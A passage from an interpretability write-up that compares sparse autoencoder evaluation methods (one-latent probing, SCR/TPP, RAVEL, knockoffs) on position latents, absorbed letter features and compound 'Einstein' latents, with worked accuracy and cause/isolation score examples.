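| Could a random model have one? | Possibly | Only if it keeps the trained embeddings | Yes, as a latent for the name |
| One-latent probing | High for "early in the sentence", near chance for SAEBench's topics | 97.5% for "starts with S" | High for "Einstein", near chance for "physicist" |
| SCR and TPP | High, if the test also zeroes its antipodal partner | Slightly reduced, because "short" keeps its S signal | Low, because removing "German" also removes "physicist" |
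| RAVEL | Not applicable | Low isolation on "short" | About 0.5 |
| Knockoffs | Selected for a position label | Selected despite the gaps | Selected if enough texts mention him |

Absorption barely lowers probing accuracy. On a balanced test, the letter latent correctly classifies 95% of S words and all other words, for an accuracy of 97.5%. The Einstein latent scores poorly, but only when the label is one of the concepts that make him up, such as physicist. If 2% of texts about physicists mention him, the latent identifies physicists with 51% accuracy.

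RAVEL is the most direct test for compounds. Suppose researchers want to give Einstein Marie Curie's nationality without changing his birth year. If one latent encodes both attributes, copying Curie's value for that latent changes both, so the cause score is 1 and the isolation score is 0. Leaving the latent unchanged reverses the two scores. The overall score is 0.5 either way, but a dictionary with separate latents for the two attributes could score close to 1. A low score could also mean that the attributes are missing from the dictionary. Probing for each one separately would help rule that out.
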